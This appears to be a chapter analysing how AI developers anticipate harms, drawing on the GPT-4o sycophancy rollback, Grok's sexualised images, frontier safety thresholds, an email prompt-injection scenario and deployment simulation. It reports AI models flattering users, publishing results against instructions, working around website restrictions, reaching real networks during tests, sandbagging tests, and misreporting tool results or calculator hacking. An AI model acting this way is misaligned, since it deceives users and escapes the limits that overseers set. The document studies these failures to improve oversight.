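In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, but it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained what had gone wrong and described the review in unusual detail.

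The problem began in training. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores a model's answers using several "reward signals", and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The company also changed how the model used more recent data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Hernan and colleagues had warned that in security, too, a combination of safe parts may not be safe.

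The update then went through several kinds of review:

- **Standard test sets.** The results generally looked good, including those on the model's behaviour.
- **Safety tests.** The tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also checked answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health.
- **A trial with a small number of users.** They seemed to like the new version.
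- **Hands-on testing by staff.** Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

OpenAI's pre-release tests did not measure sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while and the company's published rules for its models discouraged such behaviour. OpenAI researchers were also working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

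The user trial could not fill this gap. People who enjoy flattery will rate a flattering model highly, so the preference that distorted the training also made the trial look like a success. Suppose 1,000 people try a new version that pleases 700 of them with compliments and encourages five to stop taking a medicine. The average rating will probably rise, even though the harm to those five matters far more than a slightly pleasanter conversation for the 700.

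OpenAI therefore had to choose between good test results and a few testers' impressions that something was odd. It launched the update and later called this "the wrong call". The company had no test for sycophancy, a known harm, and managers gave the testers' impressions less weight than the figures. A sycophancy test might have led managers to take the testers' concern more seriously by supporting it with a figure.

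OpenAI had also misjudged how serious the harm could be. It admits that it had not focused on people who used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use that had become much more common within a year. A flattering answer could do far more damage to someone deciding whether to leave a marriage than to someone planning a holiday.

OpenAI completed the release on a Friday and could see by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a large number of people were exposed despite the quick reversal.

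OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a launch, even without perfect measurements. The tests cover a harm that had already occurred. Being able to block a launch is probably more useful, since testers could also use it for a problem they notice but cannot yet name.

### Grok and a harm that was easy to foresee

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which has since renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. It is available on Musk's social network X and through a separate app and website. According to a lawsuit described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026), all users gained access to Grok's tools for making and editing images in December 2025. Users were soon turning photographs of real people into sexualised images. The Center for Countering Digital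 Hate, a campaign group, estimated that about 23,000 of the images appeared to show children.

This harm was easy to foresee because software that undresses people in photographs already existed. Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, had fined one such site for weak age checks before it began investigating X. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) points out that X had described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" in a report on the risks of its service. Yet X rated the spread of such material as a "low risk item" because it believed that its controls worked.

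On 26 January 2026 the EU opened an investigation into whether X had reassessed these risks before adding the new features, as the Digital Services Act requires for major ones. It said that the risks "seem to have materialised" (European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026)), but opening a case does not prejudge its outcome (The Brussels Times' *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images*). British law has a similar requirement to update a risk assessment before any significant change, and Ofcom is examining whether X complied.

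Vergnolle found no mention of Grok as a risk in any of X's three annual risk reports under the EU law. She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or closely enough connected to it. If she is right, the review failed before anyone listed harms, because X had wrongly left Grok out of the system under review. An analyst using STRIDE makes the same mistake by leaving a component out of the diagram. X may have assessed Grok in a separate document, which is one of the things the Commission is trying to establish.

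The law also has gaps. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone version of Grok, because the British act generally covers such images only when users can share them with one another or the chatbot finds them by searching the internet. Britain's data protection regulator has opened a separate investigation into X and xAI, which includes the safeguards they put in place while developing Grok.

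The companies first stopped non-paying users from making or editing images. By 15 January X had told Ofcom that it had measures to prevent the Grok account on X from creating intimate images of people. In its lawsuit, Virginia calls X's statements about the changes misleading, since users could still make such images through the app and the website. The state also argues that limiting the tool to paying users merely made the abuse profitable.

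Later reports suggest that the safeguards remained weak. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual images of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, and that instructions for getting round the restrictions were circulating openly. Some of those images could predate the restrictions. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports more direct evidence from Reuters, whose journalists got Grok to make sexualised images even after telling it that the people shown had not consented.

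SpaceXSI says that such images have no place on its services and that it acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. In July it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, its first such case against a user. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* that the company was itself facing lawsuits that blamed it.

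On this account, criminals got past the company's safeguards. Virginia alleges instead that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". According to Rankin, the state's lawyers cite published instructions for Grok to "assume good intent" and not to treat words such as "teenage" as proof that someone was underage. They also argue that most large AI developers had designed their products to refuse sexualised images. Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot was gaining tens of millions of users.

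If Virginia is right, the company knew about the danger but gave more weight to growth. If SpaceXSI is right, it underestimated how hard people would try to misuse the tool. In either case, a longer list of possible harms would have helped little. No court has ruled on the allegations, and the public record does not show what the company tested before December.

The main proceedings are still open. Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November. In October, Ofcom narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content, after X fixed a fault that had let some unverified users see pornography. Ofcom has not issued a provisional finding and has promised another update this year (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The EU case was also unresolved on 3 December, when Vergnolle wrote that Europe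 may need to enforce its existing rules more than it needs new ones.

### A model that outlasted its tests

In 2026, OpenAI found a different kind of gap in its evaluations while testing a model it had not released to the public. The model could work on one problem by itself for very long periods and had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited internal use and monitored it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model took unwanted actions that existing evaluations had not captured, and that OpenAI paused access.

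In one case, the model published a result on a public website although OpenAI had told it to share results only inside the company. Staff soon withdrew the post, but several outsiders had already used the method in their own work.

OpenAI had designed its evaluations for models that worked on shorter tasks. Earlier models usually gave up when they met an obstacle, but the newer model often kept trying. Many existing safeguards also check one action at a time, so they can miss a long series of acceptable-looking steps that leads to something nobody would have approved.

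These failures, which OpenAI calls "novel", were new only in their details. Liu and colleagues had already treated software agents as possible attackers in their analysis of health-care systems. OpenAI had a general idea of the danger but lacked a test that ran long enough to reveal it.

OpenAI used the failures to build new evaluations, trained the model to retain its instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that tracks the whole task and can pause it. When OpenAI tested the new safeguards in a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, they caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged those they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access. Monitoring had found problems that the review before use missed, which is part of the case for releasing models gradually.

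### When the test causes the harm

Testing an AI agent means letting it act, so a test can hurt someone if the agent can reach the outside world. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local US government agencies. In some cases Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, and in others it worked around a restriction. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the effects as minimal, and the company notified the agencies.

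More serious cases occurred during tests of hacking ability, for which testers normally switch off some of a model's safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 an exercise on a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had deliberately left the internet connection on, as was their normal practice at the time, but had not guarded well enough against what the model might do with it.

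In four other incidents, people believed the models had no internet connection. An outside partner had built the evaluations, and Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access. A configuration error left the models online, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anyone analysing the hazards of the test itself could have started by asking what would happen if the network wasn't isolated.

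Anthropic also had trouble finding these incidents. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That search left out some transcripts, including those containing a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the company did not find until August or later. It then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this larger search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

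The wider search is reassuring, but four cases are a small test of its recall. A search with 80% recall would find all four 41% of the time (0.8⁴), and even one with 50% recall would do so about 6% of the time. The four incidents also came from the same partner's evaluations, so a search that found one would probably find the others, and might still miss an incident of another kind.

Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has now cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This follows ISO/IEC's advice that designers remove a hazard where they can, but it makes the tests less realistic. An agent may behave differently on an imitation of the web than on the real one, and the developer may discover the difference only after release.

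### Why failures look obvious afterwards

Days after Tay's launch, a commentator at The Loop called the result entirely predictable and criticized Microsoft's "seeming cluelessness". He may have been right, but hindsight bias could have made the result seem more predictable than it was.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated the effect in the 1970s. He gave people a description of a little-known historical event, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how it had supposedly ended. He then asked everyone how likely each possible ending had been. People who had been told an ending rated it as more likely than the others did, even when it was false. Their estimates were similarly inflated when he asked them to answer as if they did not know the ending.

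Hindsight bias could easily affect how people judge the GPT-4o update. OpenAI now thinks its testers' unease was "hinting at something important". But the testers may also have felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out well. If so, their doubts were a much weaker warning than they now seem.

Suppose a company reviews 100 updates, five of which would do serious harm. Its testers feel uneasy about four of the harmful updates and 19 of the harmless ones. Anyone who studies only the harmful updates will conclude that the company should have listened, since the testers were uneasy about four of the five. But if the company blocked every update that made its testers uneasy, it would block 23, and only four of them (17%) would be harmful. That might still be worth doing, because a week's delay is minor compared with serious harm to users. Deciding whether it is requires counting the harmless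 updates that would be delayed as well as the harmful ones that would be stopped.

Documents written before the outcome are the best protection against hindsight bias. Such documents exist for GPT-4o, where OpenAI's rules already discouraged sycophancy, and for Grok, where X had already written about abuse material in its risk reports. The evidence for Tay is weaker because Microsoft described its preparations only after they had failed and had an interest in making them sound thorough.

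### What failures can't show

A well-documented failure can prove that a certain step sometimes fails, but not how often, and a collection of failures can't be used to estimate how often review succeeds.

A sample of well-known failures doesn't show how often review catches flaws. For example, suppose two companies each review 1,000 products, every one of which has a dangerous flaw. One company's reviewers catch 990 of the flaws and the other's catch 500. A researcher who picks five well-known failures from each company will find that review failed in all ten cases, even though the second company let through 50 times as many flaws as the first.

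The choice of cases also distorts which step seems to fail most often. OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts of their own mistakes, while most of what outsiders know about Grok's review comes from regulators and opponents. A company that says nothing is unlikely to become a well-documented case. Harms that develop slowly are also underrepresented, because they seldom make the news the way Tay's insults did.

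Adding successes that the companies chose would not solve the problem. In Microsoft's accounts of Copilot Health and MAI-Image-1, reviewers noticed a danger and changed the product, but Microsoft picked those examples for its own report.

To estimate how often review succeeds, researchers would have to choose products before knowing how they turned out. They could draw 100 at random from the nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features that Microsoft's staff submitted for review in a year, read the reviews, and follow the products for two years. Even if none of the 100 caused serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about 3%, or 75 harmful releases among 2,500 products. At that rate, a random sample of 100 would contain no harmful products about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰).

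## What can replace a list of uses when a model has too many to list?

A pharmacy can list what its chatbot is for, but the company that trained the general-purpose model inside the chatbot has a harder job, because the same model may draft one person's contract, mark another's homework and console someone else after a funeral. Misuse cases rely on a system having a fixed set of functions, which a general-purpose model lacks.

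Other companies build on the model, adding their own instructions, data and tools, and the developer may never hear about most of these companies. If the developer doesn't know that a pharmacy uses its model, it has no reason to consider the risk from a customer's abusive partner.

New abilities and tools add more uses after release. Suppose a model can only write text at release, and six months later its developer lets it send emails and make payments. When asked to "sort out my mother's bills", the model used to write a list of instructions, but now it could empty her account. People also change how they use a model, as OpenAI found when many more users began asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

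### How much a sample leaves out

A developer could collect real conversations and sort them by kind of use. The resulting list would have gaps, but a formula named after the codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing can estimate how much they matter. Suppose the developer samples 1,000 conversations at random, and 50 of them are the only ones of their kind. For instance, one person wants a name for a racehorse, and nobody else in the sample does. The estimated share of future conversations that will be of kinds missing from the sample is

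n₁ / N = 50 / 1,000 = 5%,

where n₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and N is the size of the sample.

Shuffling the 1,000 conversations and reading them one by one shows why this works. The last conversation is of a new kind only if it is one of the 50, and the chance of that is 50 in 1,000. The chance that the next conversation will be of a new kind should be about the same.

If the model has 10 million conversations a day, 5% is 500,000. A larger sample helps, but perhaps less than the developer would like. If 200 kinds of use appeared only once in a sample of 10,000 conversations, the estimate would fall to 2%, which is still 200,000 conversations a day.

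The estimate depends on how finely the developer sorts the conversations, since a request to name a racehorse may be unique in the sample, but not if it is counted as "naming an animal". It also assumes that future conversations will resemble the sample, and a new payment tool could suddenly make them different. The estimate does not show which of the unseen uses are dangerous. A use found in one conversation in a million would probably not appear in either sample, yet it would occur about ten times a day.

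Instead of listing uses, a developer can start from the outcomes it wants to prevent, what the model can do and what it is connected to, the people who might misuse the model, or the developer's own controls.

### Working back from an outcome

There are far fewer kinds of disaster than uses of a model, so a developer can start with a disaster and work backwards to how a model could help cause it. Van Lamsweerde's anti-goal method does the same.

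The EU takes this approach to the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those who sign up go through roughly these steps before release:

1. List the risks that the model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, taking past incidents and near misses into account.
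2. Pick out the "systemic" risks, which arise from the abilities of the most advanced models, can spread widely and would have a significant impact on the EU market.
3. Add four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.
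4. Write scenarios in which each risk comes about, and work out the path that leads there.
5. Test the model and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.
6. Compare the result with limits set in advance, and release the model only if the risk is acceptable.

Signatories decide how many scenarios are appropriate and how detailed to make them. Few companies face these duties. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting say they had about 5 to 15 developers in mind.

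Companies turn such scenarios into tests by setting capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model could make a severe harm substantially more likely. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes how staff identify the main foreseeable paths to a severe harm, then define the threshold as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause it. They also set an earlier alert level to warn them if a model might cross the threshold before its next full assessment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for each risk, High and Critical.

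| | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Main risks** | CBRN attacks, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI that speeds up AI research or undermines human control | Biological and chemical attacks, cyberattacks, AI that speeds up AI research |
| **Example of a threshold** | The model helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm from CBRN attacks | The model gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat (High) |
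| **Baseline for comparison** | No generative AI | The tools available in 2021 |
| **Consequence** | Before outside release, reviewers must accept the remaining risk, based partly on a written argument that the model is safe enough | Strong safeguards before release at High, and during development as well at Critical |

Anthropic's first policy also tied capability levels to safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version in force since July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has chapters on industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap and risk reports, and it sets rules for outside review of the reports.

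A threshold can affect what a company does. In August 2026 OpenAI had early evidence that Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, postponed its largest planned run, and tightened the security of its research computers. It was also responding to a recent incident involving Hugging Face.

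On 1 September the company concluded that Astra met the threshold. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*).

This approach can fail because it relies on someone to think of both the outcome and the paths to it. Google DeepMind's framework classes a model that reaches none of the thresholds as an acceptable risk. If staff have overlooked an easier path to the same disaster, as analysts can miss a branch of an attack tree, a dangerous model could pass every test.

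Companies can also change their own thresholds. Until its 2025 revision, OpenAI said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025). It can now release a model at the High level if the safeguards are good enough. That may be a sensible policy, but outsiders can't rely on a voluntary limit staying in place.

Comparing a model with its competitors can also leave a danger in place. When Google DeepMind judges whether a release is acceptable, it may consider whether other public models have the same ability and weaker safeguards. If five companies have equally dangerous models, each can correctly argue that withdrawing its own would make little difference.

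### Starting from abilities and connections

Analysts can also start with the model, listing what it can do, how it tends to behave and what it can access, then asking what could go wrong with each combination. The European Commission's starting list for signatories includes abilities such as deceiving people and planning over long periods, tendencies such as making things up, and connections such as access to tools or critical infrastructure.

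Suppose an assistant can write persuasively, remember past conversations and write software, and has access to the user's email and calendar. Pairing each of the three abilities with each of the two kinds of access gives analysts six pairs to examine. For example, persuasive writing combined with email access could produce a convincing message to the user's boss that the user never approved. If the developer adds a payment tool, the analysts have three new pairs to consider, and they don't need to guess who will use it or why.

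Analysts should also consider connections in combination. An assistant that both reads email and makes payments might pay a fake invoice because of instructions hidden in an email. One that only reads email could misunderstand the message but couldn't pay, and one that only makes payments would need somebody to tell it whom to pay. The number of combinations grows quickly, so analysts probably have to begin with connections that allow irreversible actions, such as moving money or deleting files.

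This approach works well for deciding when to repeat an analysis. Under the EU code, developers choose what triggers extra tests, such as a change in the model's access to tools or in who can use it. Google DeepMind likewise checks whether a new version has meaningful new abilities before deciding whether to repeat its full assessment.

Testing can underestimate a model if testers give it too little time or worse tools than its users will have, or if the model deliberately underperforms. The code therefore requires signatories to test with the kinds of tools they expect people to connect to the model, and to draw out as much of its capability as a likely misuser could. They must also run open-ended tests that look for unexpected behaviour. But developers can't test connections that other companies haven't invented yet.

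An analyst looking for dangerous abilities can also overlook one that seems harmless. Flattery, for example, requires no special tools or advanced skill, so the analyst might never list it. The code's separate category for tendencies could help, because a flattering model differs from others more in how it behaves than in what it can do.

### Starting from the misuser

Another approach is to describe a potential misuser and ask how the model would add to what that person can already do. This resembles McDermott and Fox's attacker profiles, but it compares each person's chances of succeeding with and without the model.

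Analysts should look for the step in an attack that stops most people, because a model's help can raise the chance of success most there. In a four-step attack, for example, a novice might have a 90% chance of completing each of three steps but only a 5% chance at the hardest one. The chance of completing all four is then 0.9³ × 0.05, or about 4%. If a model raises the chance at the hardest step to 50%, the overall chance rises to 36%. If it instead makes the three easy steps certain to succeed, the overall chance rises only to 5%.

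The same model may do little for an expert. Someone with a 90% chance at every step already has a 66% chance overall, and raising the hardest step to 95% increases this only to 69%. This is why companies specify whose abilities they are considering. At the High level, OpenAI considers a novice who wants to make a known biological or chemical threat. One way a model can reach the Critical level is by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

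Testers can measure the difference with an uplift study. They give two similar groups the same safe stand-in for a dangerous task, let only one group use the model, and compare the results. The result depends heavily on the baseline. If testers compared each model only with last year's, they could find little improvement every year, even if the gains together turned novices into capable attackers. OpenAI avoids this in its biological and chemical threshold by using the tools of 2021 as the baseline.

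Skill is only one limit on misuse, and an uplift study can't measure how many people want to do harm. Analysts may also profile the wrong people. They might overlook a husband who needs no technical help to read his wife's messages but uses a model to interpret them or to write replies in her style. Profiles of misusers also don't cover harm to honest users, such as when a model gives them bad medical advice.

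### Checking the developer's own controls

STPA treats safety as a problem of control, and analysts can apply it to the people and programs that are supposed to keep a model safe. Analysts don't need a list of uses for this, because the system they study is the developer's own organisation.

OpenAI, for example, says it uses software to monitor its most capable models during training and tests that involve tools. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the software detecting something worrying. If the software finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

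Suppose the loss to prevent is a model breaking into another organisation's computers during a test. The control action is "pause the model", and analysts would look for ways in which it could be unsafe:

- **Not giving it:** the teams receive no alert because the monitoring doesn't cover that kind of test. Before August 2026, OpenAI did not monitor all the training and other runs in which models used tools.
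- **Giving it:** the teams pause a model that is defending the network against another model. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including this.
- **Giving it too late:** the alert and the decision each take the full 30 minutes, and the model has an hour to do damage.
- **Ending it too soon:** the teams restart the model before they have found out how it reached the internet.

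The next step is to ask why the teams would make each mistake. They might believe the network is isolated when it isn't, as happened in some tests of Anthropic's models. They might have seen so many false alarms that they dismiss a real one. Managers might reduce monitoring to save money, since it uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

Analysts could examine the decision to release a model in the same way. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders advises on the safeguards, senior management decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. All three depend on test results, so a model that underperforms in tests could mislead them all. An analyst who studied only the model's uses would have no reason to look at who receives the test results and what those people can do about them.

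STPA works best where analysts can see the controls. A model's developer can diagram its own teams and monitors in detail, but it may know nothing about how a pharmacy checks its chatbot's answers. Someone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards and run it where the developer has no control.

### An older woman loses her savings

These approaches could be applied to a more ordinary harm, such as a phone scam. Margaret, a 78-year-old widow, gets a call from a man who claims to work for her bank. He says thieves have access to her account and she must move her savings to a "safe" one. Over three days she sends him $60,000.

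Working backwards from the loss gives five steps.

| Step | What limits the scammer | What a model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Find someone with savings | Time to research people | It can search and sort public information quickly |
| Make contact | A convincing manner in the victim's language | It can write and speak fluently, and perhaps imitate a voice |
| Keep her trust for three days | One person can manage only a few conversations | It can manage hundreds and remember each one |
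| Persuade her to pay | Her doubts, and relatives who might warn her | It can suggest an answer to each doubt |
| Collect the money | Accounts that can receive it without exposing him | Little |

The model probably affects the number of conversations most. Suppose the scammer used to call 200 people a month and 2% of them paid, giving him four victims. With a model he reaches 10,000 people a month, but only 0.5% would pay because the model is less convincing. A test would find the model only a quarter as persuasive as the human, yet the scammer could now have 50 victims. But if his accounts can receive only ten payments a month, he can have at most ten victims. A bank that closes those accounts could then prevent more harm than a developer who makes the model slightly less persuasive.

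The developer should therefore test the whole scam as well as single messages. Testers could open an ordinary account, connect the model to speech software, and have it call simulated victims. They would count how many victims it persuades before the company's monitoring stops it. Testers also need harmless requests that resemble a scammer's, such as a novelist writing dialogue for a con man or a daughter asking whether her mother's caller was genuine.

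A company could guard against scams by looking for accounts that hold many similar conversations about moving money. Suppose 100 of a million accounts belong to scammers, and this monitoring catches 90 of them but also flags 1% of the honest accounts. It would flag about 10,000 honest users, so fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts would belong to scammers. Banning every flagged account would be unfair, but the company could limit the number of calls each one makes while someone reviews it.

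The scammer will respond, as in Alexander's game of move and countermove. He might spread the work over many accounts or switch to a downloadable model that nobody monitors. Safeguards on Margaret's side would still work. If she has an assistant that can make payments, it could hold any large transfer to a new recipient for a day and suggest that she call her bank on the number printed on her card.

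Analysts who start from abilities would consider scam calls as soon as the developer planned a telephone tool, even if they had not listed fraud as an outcome. Analysts who start from misusers might think of Margaret's nephew, who already pays her bills. He might ask the model to draft a document giving him control of her savings, which a monitor for large numbers of calls would not detect.

### Harms below the threshold

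Margaret's loss would fall far short of any threshold in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. More than three million people would have to lose as much as Margaret for the total to reach $200 billion.

Critics can therefore object that frameworks built around a few catastrophes overlook the harms people are most likely to suffer, such as the fraud and scams common in Rao and colleagues' data. Other harms are too diffuse to trace to one event. For example, millions of people could gradually become less willing to check what a chatbot tells them.

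OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk widen this gap. There must be a plausible path to severe harm, and the company must be able to measure the relevant ability. The harm must be new, meaning nobody could cause it in the same way, on the same scale or at the same cost with older tools. It must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. A slow loss of trust could fail several of these tests while affecting more people than a cyberattack.

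The sycophantic GPT-4o update shows that the gap matters in practice. OpenAI released the update in the same month as this version of the framework, which does not cover sycophancy.

Developers reply that these frameworks are only part of their safety work. OpenAI says its other measures cover many lesser harms, and that it limits its framework to risks that meet a high bar so the worst ones get enough attention. Google DeepMind likewise leaves other risks to Google's wider safety practices.

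There is a good argument for treating catastrophes separately. A 0.1% annual chance of a disaster that kills a million people amounts to an average of 1,000 deaths a year, but in most years nothing would happen and the danger would be easy to ignore. Developers can also improve their safeguards by learning from frequent harms, but waiting to learn from the first catastrophe may be too late.

But this argument only justifies a special process for catastrophes. It doesn't show that the ordinary process works, and the GPT-4o update went through OpenAI's ordinary process too. Also, if a company publishes thresholds for biological weapons but none for fraud, outsiders can't easily judge how much fraud it would tolerate.

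The EU code is nominally broader, since signatories must initially consider risks that include discrimination and harm to mental health, privacy and democratic processes. But four risks are compulsory, and each company decides which of the others are systemic and could conclude that none are. Scams against individuals might count as manipulation only if they reached a large population.

Rules of this kind can still lead a company to cover more risks. OpenAI does not track harmful manipulation in its own framework, but includes it in a separate document on how it meets the EU code and a Californian law. Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation but describes it as exploratory. In April 2026 it also added lower thresholds for "significant" harm, though only for CBRN attacks and for models that might undermine human control.

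In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it needed "a broader approach" than its current framework. It described changes that would extend safeguards across more of a model's training and use, but no new thresholds for common harms such as fraud. Developers have evidence about those harms that they lack for catastrophes, because people have already used earlier models in millions of conversations.

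## Can records of past use show what a new model will do?

A developer can't list everything people will ask of a general-purpose model, but it may have records of millions of requests they made to its previous model. It can use those records to learn what people use its models for and to test how a new model would answer the same requests.

In 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a tool it built to find out what people use its models for. A language model summarises each conversation without the private details, and software groups summaries that have similar meanings. The model then names the groups and sorts them into broader ones. An analyst could start at "health" and work down to "missed doses" without reading anyone's conversation or thinking of the category beforehand. Anthropic also used Clio to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation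 had broken the company's rules.

To protect privacy, Clio leaves out groups that contain too few people, so it can omit the rare uses that a safety team might most want to see. A list of uses also doesn't show how the next model will handle them.

### Replaying old conversations

In June 2026 OpenAI researchers published a method called deployment simulation, in which a developer replays past users' conversations with an unreleased model to estimate how often it will misbehave after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe roughly these steps:

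1. **Sample past conversations.** The researchers pick users' messages at random and keep each conversation up to that point. In one, a man might explain that he has missed two tablets and ask whether to take three tonight.
2. **Regenerate the last reply.** The new model answers him in place of the old one.
3. **Search for new misbehaviour.** Software looks through the new replies for problems that nobody was tracking.
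4. **Fix the measures.** For each kind of misbehaviour, the researchers write instructions that another model uses to judge replies. They then stop changing the instructions.
5. **Forecast the rates.** If 12 in 100,000 simulated replies break a rule, the forecast is that 12 in 100,000 real ones will.
6. **Check after release.** The researchers apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model.

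Users have already written the requests, so the developer doesn't have to imagine them. The last step is also valuable because it checks whether the predictions were right, and few methods for anticipating harm include such a check.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) and forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for the last three. Eleven kinds involved harmful or forbidden content, such as harassment or unsafe answers about self-harm. Most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

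The researchers compared the simulation with a test that OpenAI already used, a set of difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. The test covers nine kinds of content, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of these, the actual rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of the 13, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

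The gap is partly due to one category. No model had given an unsafe answer to any of the difficult prompts about extremism, so those prompts predicted no change for all three releases, and all three predictions counted as errors. Without extremism, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the difficult prompts score 7 out of 10. A developer also can't know before release which rates will change a lot. Across all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times.

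Only the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were a real test, because the researchers made the others when the results already existed. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, and replaced it on 20 April after improving their software. The model was out by then, but they did not look at the real rates until the next day.

The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies.

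| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating things it has reason to think untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

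OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast off by that factor would be 15 or about 7 in 100,000.

A much simpler forecast did about as well as the simulation. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 gave a closer estimate for 9 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. On the measure that Williams and colleagues had registered, the simulation was no better overall. It was closer for 8 of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. The simulation adds errors of its own, which matter most when little has changed.

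It did somewhat better against estimates from the difficult prompts, and was more accurate for 6 of 9 kinds of content. But the researchers corrected a mistake in those estimates after seeing the results, and do not treat this comparison as confirmation.

OpenAI's largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast implied a large fall from GPT-5.2's rate, but the rate tripled.

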